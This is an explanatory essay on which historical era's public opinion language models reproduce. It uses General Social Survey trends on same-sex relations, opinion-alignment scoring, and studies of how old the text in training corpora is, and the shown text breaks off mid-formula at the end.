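# Which Historical Era's Opinions Language Models Reproduce

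## What it means for a model's answers to belong to an era

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next in a passage. The software then picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the step. Developers build these models in two stages. First they assemble a corpus, a large collection of web pages, books, articles and other writing, and adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next token of that text as well as they can get it to. The result is called a base model. It doesn't reliably answer questions. It may continue a question with an answer or with more questions, since the corpus contains both.

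Everything after that is post-training. Developers train the model on example answers and then, usually, on judgments about answers. In preference tuning, raters (people paid to write or compare model answers) pick the better of two answers, and further training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the ones they chose. The chat assistants most people use have all gone through this stage.

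The two stages draw on material of different ages. A corpus holds writing from many decades, up to a cutoff, which is the date of its newest text as stated by the developer. The judgments and rules used in post-training mostly date from the few years before a model's release. Public opinion on some subjects changed a lot over those decades, so it makes sense to ask which period's public a model's answers resemble. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) uses "opinion" as shorthand. It does not credit a model with views of its own, and treats the model's answers as reflecting the people who helped make it. Likewise, a model's answers belong to an era if they match public opinion polls from those years better than polls from other years.

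### Surveys that repeat their questions

That definition requires surveys that repeatedly ask comparable people the same question. The main American source is the General Social Survey (GSS), which NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, has run since 1972. It interviewed a new sample almost every year until 1994 and has done so roughly every second year since. Each round is called a survey wave. The GSS covers adults living in US households, which excludes people in institutions, and until 2004 it also excluded anyone who could not do the interview in English. NORC repeats a core set of questions across waves and avoids rewording them, to keep the answers comparable. The nearest equivalent for other countries is the World Values Survey, which has put a common questionnaire to national samples since 1981, in waves several years apart.

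NORC archives each wave's data about six months after interviewing ends, and it announced the 2024 dataset in June 2025 (*America's Social Mirror*, 2025). A model with a cutoff in early 2025 could therefore have been trained on much of what Americans wrote in 2024 but not on that year's survey results.

### How fast opinion can move

Answers to one GSS question show how quickly public opinion can change. Interviewers ask about "sexual relations between two adults of the same sex," and *Sexual morality*, an analysis of GSS trends, lists the four possible answers as always wrong, almost always wrong, wrong only sometimes, and not wrong at all. According to *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?* (Ghenis, 2026), a preprint on predicting survey trends, the share choosing "not wrong at all" rose from 11 percent in 1973 to 13 in 1990, 29 in 2000, 42 in 2010, 57 in 2018 and 62 in 2021.

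The survey's raw counts support these figures. The documentation page *homosex*, named after the survey's label for the item, lists how many people gave each answer in each wave up to 2022. Dividing each count by the number of people who chose any of the four answers gives the following shares.

| Wave | People choosing one of the four answers | "Not wrong at all" | "Always wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
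| 1973 | 1,417 | 11% | 74% |
| 1990 | 872 | 13% | 76% |
| 2000 | 1,697 | 29% | 59% |
| 2010 | 1,223 | 42% | 45% |
| 2018 | 1,495 | 57% | 33% |
| 2021 | 2,611 | 62% | 27% |
| 2022 | 2,249 | 61% | 29% |

NORC advises analysts to weight the survey's answers, rather than use raw counts, so that the sample better represents the adult population. Published figures sometimes differ from the raw counts by a percentage point, probably because of the weighting, but no conclusion below depends on a difference that small. For example, *Not Wrong at All* (2022) gives 43 percent for 2010 and 61 percent for 2021, and *Political alignment and beliefs about homosexuality* gives 58 percent for 2018.

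The 2024 wave broke the trend. Ghenis, using NORC's data file for 1972 to 2024, puts the share at about 55 percent. The counts in *homosex* end at 2022, so they can't be used to check that figure. With around 2,000 respondents a wave, the drop of roughly six points from 2022 is too large to put down to sampling error. It is harder to tell whether opinion itself changed, because NORC changed its methods during the pandemic. Nearly all earlier interviews were face to face. The 2021 wave ran mainly on the web, and the 2022 and 2024 waves mixed web, telephone and face-to-face interviews. NORC's *What's New in 2024* warns that changes seen in these three waves may come from the new methods, from real change, or from both. One visible trace of the new methods is that 153 people answered "don't know" in 2000 and only 9 did in 2021, from a larger group.

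Still, there are two reasons to think the fall is at least partly real. First, the 2024 wave repeated the design of the 2022 wave, so the change in survey methods came before the drop. Second, a separate Gallup series also declined. *U.S. Support for LGBTQ+ Issues Remains Down From Peak* (2026) reports that the share of Americans calling gay or lesbian relations morally acceptable rose from 40 percent in 2001 to 71 percent in 2022, then fell to 64 percent in 2023 and stood at 62 percent in May 2026, with most of the fall among Republicans. It therefore seems fairly certain that acceptance fell after 2022, but the exact size of the GSS drop is much less certain.

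Between 1990 and 2021 the share rose by 49 points, or about 1.6 points a year. A model whose answers lagged ten years behind the public during that period would therefore have been off by about 16 points on this question. Few questions are as useful for dating a model's answers. *Sexual morality* finds that disapproval of extramarital sex has barely changed in more than fifty years, so a model that condemns affairs could match any survey wave. Even the same-sex item can't distinguish 1973 from 1990, because opinion hardly moved between those years, and since the reversal it distinguishes 2018 from 2024 poorly.

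An era is also different from a generation. Opinion can shift because younger people replace older ones, or because people of every age change their minds. *Sexual morality* separates these two causes by estimating one effect for each birth cohort (people born in the same span of years) and another for each survey year. For most of its questions about sex, the cohorts account for more of the change. On same-sex relations, the survey year also contributes substantially, which means that many people changed their answers. A model that reproduces the opinions of 1990 is therefore not simply reproducing the opinions of people who were old in 2021.

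### Scoring the match

Comparing a model with a survey wave takes a number for how close two sets of answers are. The usual one is the alignment score that Santurkar and colleagues introduced with OpinionQA, their collection of American survey questions for testing models. Its main ingredient is the Wasserstein distance. Picture each answer option as a box on a line, in order from "always wrong" to "not wrong at all", with the public's answers piled up in the boxes. The distance is the least work needed to rearrange that pile into the model's pile, where work means the share of answers moved times the number of boxes they travel. For a question with N options, the largest possible distance is N − 1, when everybody stands at one end and the model at the other. The score is then

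alignment = average over questions of [1 − distance / (N − 1)]

and it runs from 0 to 1, with 1 for a perfect match.

The distance takes account of the order of the answers. In an example from Santurkar and colleagues, every person surveyed answers "a great deal" on a four-step scale. One model puts all its probability on the next step, "a fair amount", and another puts all of it on "not at all". A measure based only on exact matches would rate the two models equally wrong, but the alignment score is 0.67 for the first and 0 for the second. Refusals have no position on the scale, so they are left out of the calculation and compared separately. A hedging option at the end of the list, such as "neither", counts as the middle of the scale.

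Merging the three disapproving answers on the same-sex item into "wrong" leaves two options, "wrong" and "not wrong at all". N − 1 is then 1, and the distance is the gap between the model's and the survey wave's percentages for "not wrong at all". For a hypothetical model at 70 percent, the gap from 1990 is 70 − 13 = 57 points, and the score is 1 − 0.57 = 0.43. It scores 0.59 against 2000, 0.72 against 2010, 0.87 against 2018, 0.92 against 2021 and 0.85 against 2024. A model's implicit anchor is the wave closest to its answer when the question names no year. Among these waves, this model's anchor is 2021.

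Merging the options makes little difference here, because few respondents ever chose the middle answers. The American public of 1990 scores 0.50 against the American public of 2021 with all four options, and 0.51 with two. The score is still about half of the maximum, even though this is one of the fastest changes of opinion on record. A score of 0.85 can sound like close agreement even when there is a gap of 15 points.

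The score also doesn't show whether a model is above or below the public it is compared with. A model at 54 percent and a model at 70 percent both score 0.92 against 2021, though the first is below that year's public and the second is above it. The implicit anchor is also just the nearest wave, which may still be far from the model's answer. A model at 98 percent has 2021 as its anchor, with a score of 0.64, even though no American public on record has given that answer.

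Averaging scores across questions can hide the era a model's answers belong to. If public opinion changed on only ten of a hundred questions, a model that matches the public perfectly on the other ninety but scores 0.5 on those ten still averages 0.95. How the score changes from one survey wave to the next, on questions where public opinion changed, is therefore more useful for dating a model than how high the score is.

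### Three ways of reading a model's answer

A survey gets percentages by asking many people once. A model is a single system, and researchers have three ways of getting percentages from it.

Researchers can measure a model's answers by reading token probabilities. Santurkar and colleagues present a question with lettered options and record the probability that the model assigns to each letter as the next token. They ignore all other tokens and rescale the letters' probabilities to sum to one. If the letter for "not wrong at all" gets 0.42, the letters for the other three answers get 0.18 between them, and other tokens get the remaining 0.40, the rescaled share for "not wrong at all" is 0.42 / 0.60, or 70 percent. The method is exact, takes little compute, and suits base models, which may never answer in a full sentence. However, it discards whatever the model would have written instead of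 a letter, and it requires access to the probabilities, which developers do not always give. Models can also be sensitive to the layout of a question, so Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with other templates and with the options in a different order.

Repeated sampling is closer to how people use a chat assistant. The researcher asks the same question many times, lets the model write its answer and counts the results. This works with models that reason at length before they answer, but the results are noisy. With a hundred runs, the margin of error around a true 70 percent is about nine points either way, which is as much as the same-sex item changes in five or six years. The result also depends on temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. At zero the model always picks the most likely token, so a model that leans 70 percent toward an answer can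 give that answer in every run.

The third way is to ask the model what percentage of Americans would choose each option. Ghenis used a similar method. He told the model that it was a social scientist in 2021, gave it the same-sex series up to that year, and asked for the 2024 share as a single number. This method tests what a model has learned about the public, while the other two record the answer it gives when asked the question directly.

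A model's own answers to a survey question can differ widely from its estimate of how the public would answer. A model might choose "not wrong at all" in 98 runs out of 100 and also give 61 percent as the share of Americans who would choose it. The 98 percent is higher than the share in any survey wave, while the 61 percent is accurate for 2022. Both are reasonable ways to match a model to an era, so a claim that a model "has the opinions of 2022" is hard to interpret unless the researcher says how the answer was obtained.

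### Two expected pulls

The way developers build models suggests two hypotheses about what influences the era of their answers. The first is that old text pulls a base model's answers toward the past. If writing reflects the opinions of its time and the corpus spans decades, the model should reproduce a blend of past publics' opinions and lag behind the public at its cutoff. Suppose the text about same-sex relations in a corpus ending in 2021 were ten years old on average. With opinion changing by 1.6 points a year, the base model would be near 46 percent, close to the public of 2012. This estimate assumes that each view has the same share of the text as of the population, which is doubtful because the people who write about an issue are not a random sample of those who have an opinion on it.

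The second is that recent tuning moves the finished model's opinions closer to the present, because raters and rule writers apply the standards of their own day. If so, a post-trained model should sit closer to the latest waves than its base model does, and the difference should be largest on the questions where opinion moved most. But the same result would be expected if raters and rule writers were more liberal than the public of any year. From 1990 to 2021 the two explanations predicted the same thing on the same-sex item, because later waves were also more accepting. Acceptance fell after 2022, which makes it possible in principle to tell them apart. If tuning reflects the standards of the day, models tuned on judgments from 2024 or later should be somewhat less accepting than models tuned on judgments from 2021. If it reflects the liberal leanings of the people involved, there is no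 reason to expect a drop.

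## What written text keeps of an era's opinions

The estimate that put a lagging base model near 46 percent on same-sex relations assumed that the share of text expressing a view matches the share of people who hold it. That assumption is doubtful, partly because a few people write most of the text.

Opinion prevalence is the share of a population that holds a view. Discourse share is the share of the text on an issue that expresses the view. Call the prevalence p, the average amount that holders of the view write about the issue a, and the average amount that everyone else writes about it b. Then

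discourse share = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

Treating written text as a poll can make a minority view look like a majority one. Suppose that 30 percent of people hold a view, and each of them writes three times as much about the issue as each of the other 70 percent. The holders contribute 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 units of text and the others 0.7 × 1 = 0.7, so the view fills 0.9 / 1.6, or 56 percent, of the text.

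Only the ratio of a to b matters, and if the two rates are equal, discourse share equals prevalence. For old text, it makes sense to count only the writing that has survived. The ratio then combines several filters: who could write, whose work publishers accepted, who wrote often, who bothered to argue, and whose writing libraries kept and scanned. Advantages at successive stages multiply. If a view had a 1.5-fold advantage at each of these five stages, the ratio would be about 7.6, and a 30 percent minority would fill 76 percent of the text. Estimating prevalence from the text requires the same ratio, which cannot be determined from the text alone.

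### Who could write and get into print

*Time Machine Experiments* (2026), a study in which people conversed with a language model limited to the period up to 1930, warns that surviving corpora over-represent literate and institutionally connected groups. These corpora hold less evidence of everyday speech and of marginalised populations. Nearly all American adults could write by the decades that the General Social Survey covers, so literacy matters less for that period, but most adults still never published anything.

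Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Chronologic* when they built a test of how well language models represent English writing from 1831 to 1930. They began with a random selection from a digitised library collection, then searched for perspectives it lacked. They added works by women, the life story of a formerly enslaved man, and English-language titles published in cities such as Bombay and Tokyo. They concede that a test built on published writing still draws disproportionately on elite experience. They think it would be very difficult to build a test of whether a model represents a random sample of people from the streets of 1850.

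The amount of published text also doesn't reflect how many people read it. *Characterizing the Google Books corpus* (Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds, 2015) describes Google's collection of scanned books as in effect a library with one copy of each title. A book that nobody read counts as much as a bestseller, and an author who writes eleven novels counts eleven times. Upton Sinclair wrote eleven novels about a character called Lanny Budd between 1940 and 1953, and in the English fiction part of the collection, "Lanny" appears more often than "Hitler" during most of the Second World War. A naive count of words would wrongly suggest that the public thought more about Lanny Budd than about Hitler.

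### Who posts often

People can post on social media without a publisher, but a small group still writes most of the text. Pew Research Center (2019) linked survey answers to Twitter accounts and found that the most active 10 percent of American users wrote 80 percent of all tweets by Americans, or 36 times as much per person as the rest. Pew Research Center's *The Behaviors and Attitudes of U.S. Adults on Twitter* covered three months of 2021 and found that the most active quarter of users produced 97 percent of the tweets. Those users posted a median of 65 tweets a month, while the median for everyone else was zero.

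Even fewer people write political text. infoDOCKET (2019) relays another Pew analysis, which covered the year around the 2018 midterm elections. About 22 percent of American adults used Twitter, and 39 percent of the users with public accounts tweeted about national politics at least once that year. Together, these figures imply that fewer than one adult in ten tweeted publicly on the subject.

Concentration biases the text only if frequent posters hold different views from everyone else, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. In 2019 Pew Research Center found only modest differences in many attitudes between people who tweet often and people who do not. In the 2021 data, 44 percent of high-volume users were under 30, against 20 percent of low-volume users. High-volume users were also much more likely to say that they use the site to express opinions (77 percent against 29). A Pew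 analysis quoted in Hot Air's *Survey* (2020) found that the most active tenth of users wrote 92 percent of tweets by American adults, and that 69 percent of this tenth were Democrats or leaned Democratic. Pew had also found more Democrats than Republicans on the platform as a whole, so frequent posting can't explain all of that lean.

When posting is this concentrated, a moderate difference in views between the most active users and the rest is enough to matter. If half of the most active tenth and 30 percent of the other users hold an opinion, its prevalence among users is 32 percent. With the 2019 split of tweets, and assuming that people within each group post at the same rate whatever they think, its discourse share is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 30 = 46 percent, which corresponds to a writing-rate ratio of about 1.8. The Pew figures all predate the platform's sale in 2022, so they may not hold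 for what people post there now.

### Views people argue for and views they assume

When writing, people also leave out what they expect readers to know already. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) call the resulting mismatch between the world and its description "reporting bias". Their counts come from roughly a trillion words of web text from around 2006, in which "murdered" occurs 2.8 million times, "breathed" 725,000 times and "hugged" 610,000 times. People write "was late" about fifteen times as often as "was on time", and "won the race" more than six times as often as "lost the race", although most races have at least as many losers as winners. In 2006 the United States had 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes, but plane crashes come up more than twice as often in the text.

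Gordon and Van Durme attribute this to writers skipping what is obvious, because they try to be informative, and choosing subjects that interest people. These counts concern events and facts, so applying them to opinions is an extrapolation, though it seems a reasonable one. Few Americans today write essays in favour of women's right to vote, because hardly any of their readers would disagree. If the extrapolation holds, how much people write about a view they hold depends on how many others share it. For example, if 95 percent of people hold a view and each writes a tenth as much about it as each dissenter does, the view fills only 66 percent of the text on the subject, and a near-consensus looks like an active dispute.

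Written text doesn't always favour minority opinions. People with an unpopular opinion may have more to argue for, but they may also have good reasons to keep quiet. Americans who saw nothing wrong with same-sex relations in 1973 risked their jobs by saying so in print. Which pressure was stronger probably varied by issue and decade.

Views that writers assume but don't state still leave traces in text. Gordon and Van Durme give the example "Both my legs hurt", which implies that people normally have two legs without stating it. Similarly, an etiquette book that advises husbands and wives and never mentions any other kind of couple conveys the norm of its time without arguing for it. A base model trains on these sentences too, so a researcher who counts only explicit arguments for and against a view may misjudge what the model could learn from the text.

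### What libraries kept and companies scanned

For its first public dataset, Google used about 5 million of the 15 million books it had digitised, most of them from university libraries. It selected them for the quality of their scanned text and catalogue data. Pechenick and colleagues examined how the vocabulary of this collection and its larger successor changed from decade to decade, measuring how much each word contributed to the total difference. Between the 1950s and the 1980s, opening and closing parentheses contributed most to the change in the general English set. "Model", "data" and "percent" also rose, and capitalised "Figure" became more common than "figure" during the 1960s.

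They attribute this to the growing share of scientific and medical writing in the collection through the twentieth century. Even the first version of the set labelled "fiction" contained a good deal of medical literature. Only the second version of the fiction set was largely free of this problem.

A change in what a collection contains can easily be mistaken for a change in the culture. Earlier researchers had noticed that mentions of any given year fade faster in later decades, and inferred that society was forgetting the past more quickly. Pechenick and colleagues found that these mentions also peak higher over time in the general collection, but not in the second fiction set. They attribute the pattern to citations in scientific texts and think it casts strong doubt on the earlier inference. Similarly, if academics are more liberal than the public on some issue, and academic writing makes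 up more of the collection each decade, the collection will become more liberal on that issue even if nobody changes their mind.

Copyright adds a further distortion, because English text from before 1931 is the easiest to obtain and use. Underwood and colleagues report that the supply of text available for training peaks in the century before 1930. Farr (2026), in *The Archive is Not a Toy*, criticises the makers of Talkie, a model trained on such text, for using data that was easy to find instead of developing a representative corpus. Broadstreet's *History LLMs* reports the broader complaint that no such model is a neutral reconstruction of the past, because what archives preserved, what institutions digitised and which languages dominate all shape it. Levchenko (2026) argues that the training data of modern language models probably also over-represents canonical works, such as Alessandro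 Manzoni's nineteenth-century novel *I promessi sposi*, because publishers reissue them and libraries digitise them repeatedly.

### From surviving text to a past public

In *What Do Historical Language Models Model?*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Poibeau (2026) argues that models trained on old writing represent the structure of surviving archives, which literacy, genre and preservation have all biased. Some behavioural scientists hope such models will reproduce the mentality of the people who lived then, but in his view they do not simulate past minds or populations. He proposes a "validity ladder" that separates textual, discursive and population-level claims.

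On same-sex relations, a textual claim might be that certain words appear together in surviving documents from 1990, which anyone with the documents can check. A discursive claim might be that writers in 1990 usually treated the subject as a matter of public health. To support that, a researcher needs to know whose writing the archive contains and whose it lacks. The claim that 13 percent of Americans saw nothing wrong with same-sex relations is about a population, most of whom wrote nothing on the subject that survives. A model trained on the documents can support the first claim well and the second to some extent, but the third requires evidence from outside the text.

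For periods before opinion surveys, this argument is hard to answer. A model can imitate a period's style very well and still get its attitudes wrong. Underwood and colleagues asked recent commercial models to write as someone from a given year. A trained classifier often dated the results to within a few years of the target, but the content was still recognisable as pastiche. The models exaggerated differences from present-day norms, for example by making female characters too pious.

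The position is better for the decades since 1972, because the General Social Survey supplies the prevalence directly. If researchers also measure the discourse share s, they can solve for the missing ratio:

a / b = [s / (1 − s)] / [p / (1 − p)]

If 31 percent of the text on same-sex relations from 1990 had been accepting, and 13 percent of the public was accepting, the ratio of the accepting side's writing rate to the other side's would have been 3. The measurement would have to be repeated for each issue and period because the ratio may change. Neither Pew nor Pechenick and colleagues measured writing rates for the two sides of a question, so plausible values have to come from indirect evidence.

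### Supreme Court cases as a test

*Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu, Santosh and colleagues, 2025) compares the leanings of language models with both surveyed opinion and the text the models trained on. The survey, by political scientists, covered 32 cases before the US Supreme Court, on subjects such as abortion, voting rights and the death penalty. For each case, between 1,500 and 2,158 Americans chose one of two positions. One question was whether states could prohibit in-person religious gatherings during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Court had ruled that they could not, and 53.6 percent of respondents agreed, including 77 percent of Republicans and 29 percent of Democrats.

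Xu and colleagues asked eight models the same questions. They used six versions of each question and sampled five answers to each version, so every model gave 30 answers per case. They treated the share of answers that sided with the Court as the model's position.

To measure each corpus's position on a case, Xu and colleagues searched five public corpora for documents that matched keywords for the case, including the names of the parties. A language model, Llama3-70B, then rated how strongly each document supported the Court's decision, on a scale from 1 to 5, or marked it as unrelated. The corpus's position was the average rating for the case, converted to a number between 0 and 1. As a check, a human annotator rated 60 of the documents, and the rank correlation with Llama3-70B's ratings was 0.68. Finally, the researchers calculated how closely each model's positions tracked those of each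 corpus and each group of people across the 32 cases.

The clearest result is for two versions of OLMo, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has published the model's training corpus, Dolma. Their positions correlated with Dolma's at 0.63 and 0.57, and both matched Dolma significantly better than they matched the public, Democrats or Republicans. GPT-4o also matched corpora better than people. The result for Llama3-70B was less clear. It correlated at 0.53 with RedPajama, a public approximation of its corpus, and at 0.48 with Democratic respondents, a difference that could be due to chance. T0, an older model, correlated significantly only with the general public. BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, did not correlate significantly with the corpora closest to its own training data.

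Xu and colleagues conclude that models strongly reflect the leanings of their training data. The results are consistent with that, but they fall well short of proving it, for several reasons:

- Thirty-two cases is a small number. A correlation of 0.63 from a sample of that size is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.36 to 0.80.
- Only OLMo's exact corpus is known. GPT-4o also correlates with Dolma, although OpenAI has not disclosed what it trained on. That may be because large web corpora resemble one another, in which case a match with Dolma doesn't single out Dolma as the cause.
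- Llama3-70B rated the documents and was also one of the models tested. If its own leanings affected its ratings, and other models share those leanings, some of the correlation comes from the rater.
- All eight models had been through post-training. Xu and colleagues found no correlation between OLMo and its tuning data, but those datasets contained relevant documents for only 15 cases in one and 10 in the other, which is too few to rule much out.

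The study therefore gives moderate support to a link between a model's leanings and the text of its corpus, and weaker support to the claim that the corpus causes those leanings. It also can't show which era's opinions a model reproduces. Correlation ignores levels, so a model whose support for every ruling was 20 points above the corpus figure would still have a correlation of 1. The corpus figure itself is the share of explicit arguments in the corpus that favor each ruling, regardless of when the documents were written.

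### Text ahead of its public and text behind it

The formula shows how unequal writing rates would affect a date. For each share of Americans who answered "not wrong at all", the table gives the share of text that would be accepting if people with that view wrote three times as much about the subject as everyone else, or a third as much.

| Year | Public | Text, if accepting people write three times as much | Text, if they write a third as much |
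|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 13% | 31% | 5% |
| 2000 | 29% | 55% | 12% |
| 2010 | 42% | 68% | 19% |
| 2018 | 57% | 80% | 31% |
| 2021 | 62% | 83% | 35% |

With a ratio of three, text from 1990 would resemble the public of about 2001, and text from 2000 would resemble the public of about 2017. Text from 2010 or later would express more acceptance than the public did in any survey wave. With a ratio of one third, text from 2021 would resemble the public of about 2005. The same ratio produces different errors in years because opinion moved faster in some decades than in others. A corpus can be decades off on one question and nearly right on another, even if all its documents are correctly dated.

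Text is likely to reflect a change in opinion before most of the public accepts it when the people campaigning for the change, or reporting on it, write more than those content with things as they are. Politicians, media outlets and advocacy organisations are highly visible on political Twitter, according to Pew's analysis in infoDOCKET. Frequent posters also tend to be young, which has the same effect on issues where the young are more liberal. Books may show a similar pattern. Pechenick and colleagues found "gay", "lesbian" and "gender" among the words that rose most in English fiction between the 1980s and the 1990s, when most Americans still called same-sex relations always wrong. But word counts don't show what the novels said about gay people, so this is evidence of more attention to the subject, not necessarily more acceptance.

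Published text lags behind public opinion when old writing is reissued. Google Books files a new edition under its own year of publication, so a 1950 novel reissued in 1990 can count again as text from 1990. Writing also takes time to respond to events. Pechenick and colleagues cite an analysis of emotional language in books that found a lag of roughly a decade. On the same-sex question, text that lagged by ten years in 2010 would have been off by 13 points.

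Both errors can occur at once and cancel out. Suppose accepting people always wrote three times as much as others, and 40 percent of the text on the subject circulating in 2021 was reprinted from 1990. The new text would be 83 percent accepting and the old text 31 percent. Together they would be 62 percent accepting, the same as the share of the public that gave that answer in 2021.

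## How old the text in training corpora is

Few documents in a training corpus carry a reliable date, so even a large share of text reprinted from decades ago would be hard to recognise. Most training text comes from Common Crawl, a free archive that has been online since 2007. Its software visits web pages, saves copies and releases them roughly every month in batches called dumps. A dump records when the software fetched a page, but not when the text was written.

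### Four dates for one page

For a study of opinion, the date that matters is when someone wrote the text. Other dates are often easier to find, but they can mislead. For example, a newspaper might publish a column in 1975 about a 1973 court ruling, then put it on its website in 2004. The Internet Archive, a library that preserves web pages, might first save the page in 2006, and Common Crawl might fetch it in 2019.

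The crawl date can only be too late, because a page must exist before software can copy it. The first-archived date is usually closer, but it is too late if the archive took months to find the page, or if the page reproduces older writing, as the column does. It is too early if the owner rewrites the page after the archive's first visit. A charity's front page may have had the same address since 1999 but contain text from last week. Dates mentioned in the text often refer to the events described, so a 2019 article about the Stonewall riots could be misdated to 1969.

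*Temporal Preference Optimization for Unsupervised Retrieval* (2026), a paper on search systems that favour text from the right period, warns that the dates attached to individual documents are often noisy, missing or inconsistent. Its method treats every document in a Wikipedia dump as dating from when the dump was collected, on the grounds that "last week" in a 2020 dump refers to 2020. This is reasonable for an encyclopedia that volunteers keep revising, but not for a newspaper column from 1975, in which "last week" refers to 1975 whenever the text was collected.

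### Dating pages by their web addresses

C4, one of the first very large public corpora, is a filtered version of Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot, with about 156 billion tokens from 365 million pages. For *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) randomly sampled one million of its web addresses and looked up when the Internet Archive had first indexed them. They estimate that 92 percent of the pages date from 2011 to 2019. The rest form a long tail that includes a noticeable amount of text written 10 to 20 years before the crawl.

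The archive had indexed only about 65 percent of C4's addresses. If the 92 percent covers only those addresses, the estimate places about 60 percent of all pages in 2011–2019 and leaves 35 percent undated. The undated pages could be newer than average, because the archive had less time to index them, or old and obscure.

These dates can also make old writing look newer than it is. The website that contributed the most tokens to C4 is patents.google.com, and many of its patents began as paper documents that patent offices or Google later scanned. A patent from 1960 can't have a first-archived date earlier than 1996. The share of C4 written before 2011 is therefore probably higher than the 8 percent of pages dated before then.

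Even so, C4 looks younger than the hypothetical corpus described earlier, whose text was ten years old on average. If the pages from 2011 to 2019 are spread evenly over those years, and the older ones were about 15 years old at the time of the crawl, the average page was about five years old. On the same assumptions as before, a five-year lag would put a model about 8 points behind the public on same-sex relations, rather than 16, if pages on that subject are as old as the rest.

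Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023), in *What's In My Big Data?*, extended the method to several other corpora. S2ORC and peS2o, two collections of academic papers, have reliable creation dates, so the researchers counted documents by year. For web corpora, they used the date a document was first archived or the date it entered the corpus, whichever was earlier. They checked 10,000 random documents from each corpus because the archive's lookup service is slow to query in bulk.

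Most documents in two of the web corpora, RedPajama and OSCAR (a multilingual corpus built from Common Crawl), dated from the five years before September 2023. Other corpora had more text from the early 2010s and before, and the two academic collections included a noticeable share from before the internet. With 10,000 documents, sampling error is at most about one percentage point. The dating method introduces much more error, because a page that the archive never indexed gets the date on which it entered the corpus, which makes it look newer than it is.

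Elazar and colleagues also used a cruder clue to age: older websites are more likely to have addresses that begin with "http" than with the more secure "https". In OSCAR, 87.6 percent of addresses begin with "https", against 62.5 percent in C4. This fits with OSCAR being newer, but an address can't show how old the text on a site is, because a newspaper that switches to "https" changes the addresses of its old articles too.

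### Finding a model's effective cutoff

Wikipedia offers a way around the dating problem, because it keeps every past version of a page with the date of each edit. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, used these versions to find a model's effective cutoff, the date whose version of a source the model predicts best. They measured prediction with perplexity. For a passage of n tokens, where the model gives each actual next token a probability p, the formula is

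perplexity = exp(−(sum of ln p) / n)

Lower perplexity means better prediction. If a model gives every token in a passage a probability of 1 in 20, its perplexity on that passage is 20.

The test has five steps:

1. Collect about 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia pages, each as it stood in every month from April 2016 to April 2023. That gives 85 versions of each page.
2. Measure the model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version.
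3. For each month, drop the highest and lowest 2.5 percent of the measurements and average the rest. This removes oddities such as a page that was briefly replaced by a redirect.
4. Rescale the monthly averages for each model to run from 0 to 1, since raw perplexities of unrelated models aren't comparable.
5. Take the month with the lowest value as the effective cutoff. The low point is often broad, so Cheng and colleagues advise treating it as a range of dates.

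Models trained on the Pile, a collection of 22 datasets, best predicted Wikipedia versions from March 2020. This matches the documented date of the Wikipedia copy in the Pile, which is repeated three times. Models trained on RedPajama best predicted versions from mid-2019, although their training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, nearly four years later.

To find out why, Cheng and colleagues searched the training data for the ten documents most similar to each Wikipedia page. They kept a document only if changing no more than 20 percent of its characters would turn it into some dated version of the page, then assigned it to the month of the closest version. More than 80 percent of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama were versions from before 2023. Most came from Common Crawl, which had collected copies of Wikipedia pages from across the web, many of them years old.

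Developers try to remove repeated documents but miss many. Cheng and colleagues found ten copies of one version of Adam Sandler's Wikipedia page in RedPajama's Common Crawl data. In the corpus behind the Falcon models, they found two versions of the Wikipedia page on the Qing dynasty that differed only in their reference numbers. The developers of that corpus had excluded Wikipedia's own site, but copies on other sites remained. A Falcon model trained only on that corpus best predicted Wikipedia versions from around January 2020, although its web data ran to February 2023.

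News articles gave a different result when Cheng and colleagues repeated the test with 500 *New York Times* articles published in each month from January 2016 to July 2020. They tested only models whose web data ended in 2020, and perplexity rose for articles published after early that year, in line with the models' stated cutoffs. A newspaper rarely rewrites an article after publication, so a corpus is unlikely to contain both old and new versions of it. In this respect, opinion columns and blog posts are more like news articles than like Wikipedia pages. The four-year lag in RedPajama is good evidence that new dumps contain old text, but it doesn't mean that everything in the corpus is four years behind.

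Even for Wikipedia, the effective cutoff is not the average age of the text. The test covers only seven years, so it can't detect any influence from the 1990s. It also measures how well a model predicts the wording of encyclopedia articles, and most of that text has nothing to do with public attitudes.

The more recent *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) estimates which year a model treats as the present, which it calls the "associative current year". It compares this year in OLMo 2, an open model, with counts from the training data, such as how often each verb tense follows a phrase like "In 2021 there". It concludes that the distribution of the training data shapes the associative current year, which accurately reflects the data's cutoff. This is consistent with the Wikipedia result, since a few sentences that treat 2023 as the present may be enough for a model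 to do the same, even if most of its training text is older.

### Web text up to 2025

Newer corpora draw on many dumps, often spanning more than a decade. *TiC-LM* (2025), a project on keeping models up to date, assembled 2.9 trillion tokens of English from 114 Common Crawl dumps released between May 2013 and July 2024. *Teuken-7B-Base & Teuken-7B-Instruct* (Ali, Fromm and colleagues, 2024) lists the 60 dumps that supplied most of the web text for its models, which cover the European Union's 24 official languages. Eight of the dumps date from 2014 to 2017 and 52 from 2018 to 2023. These counts somewhat overstate the share of recent text because, according to Ali and colleagues, the early dumps were often larger.

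*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, October 2026) compares three widely used corpora by crawl year: FineWeb-Edu (2013 to 2025), DCLM-Baseline (2013 to 2022) and Nemotron-CC v1 (2013 to 2024). In all three, documents grew longer and more repetitive over time, and the mix of subjects moved steadily away from that of 2013. The paper also averages numerical representations of the documents' meaning for each year. By this measure, the drift within one corpus could be as large as the difference between DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC in 2013.

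They then trained a separate small model on each crawl year of each corpus and tested it on the other years. Write L(s, t) for the prediction error, or loss, on text from year t of a model trained on year s. The excess loss is

ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t)

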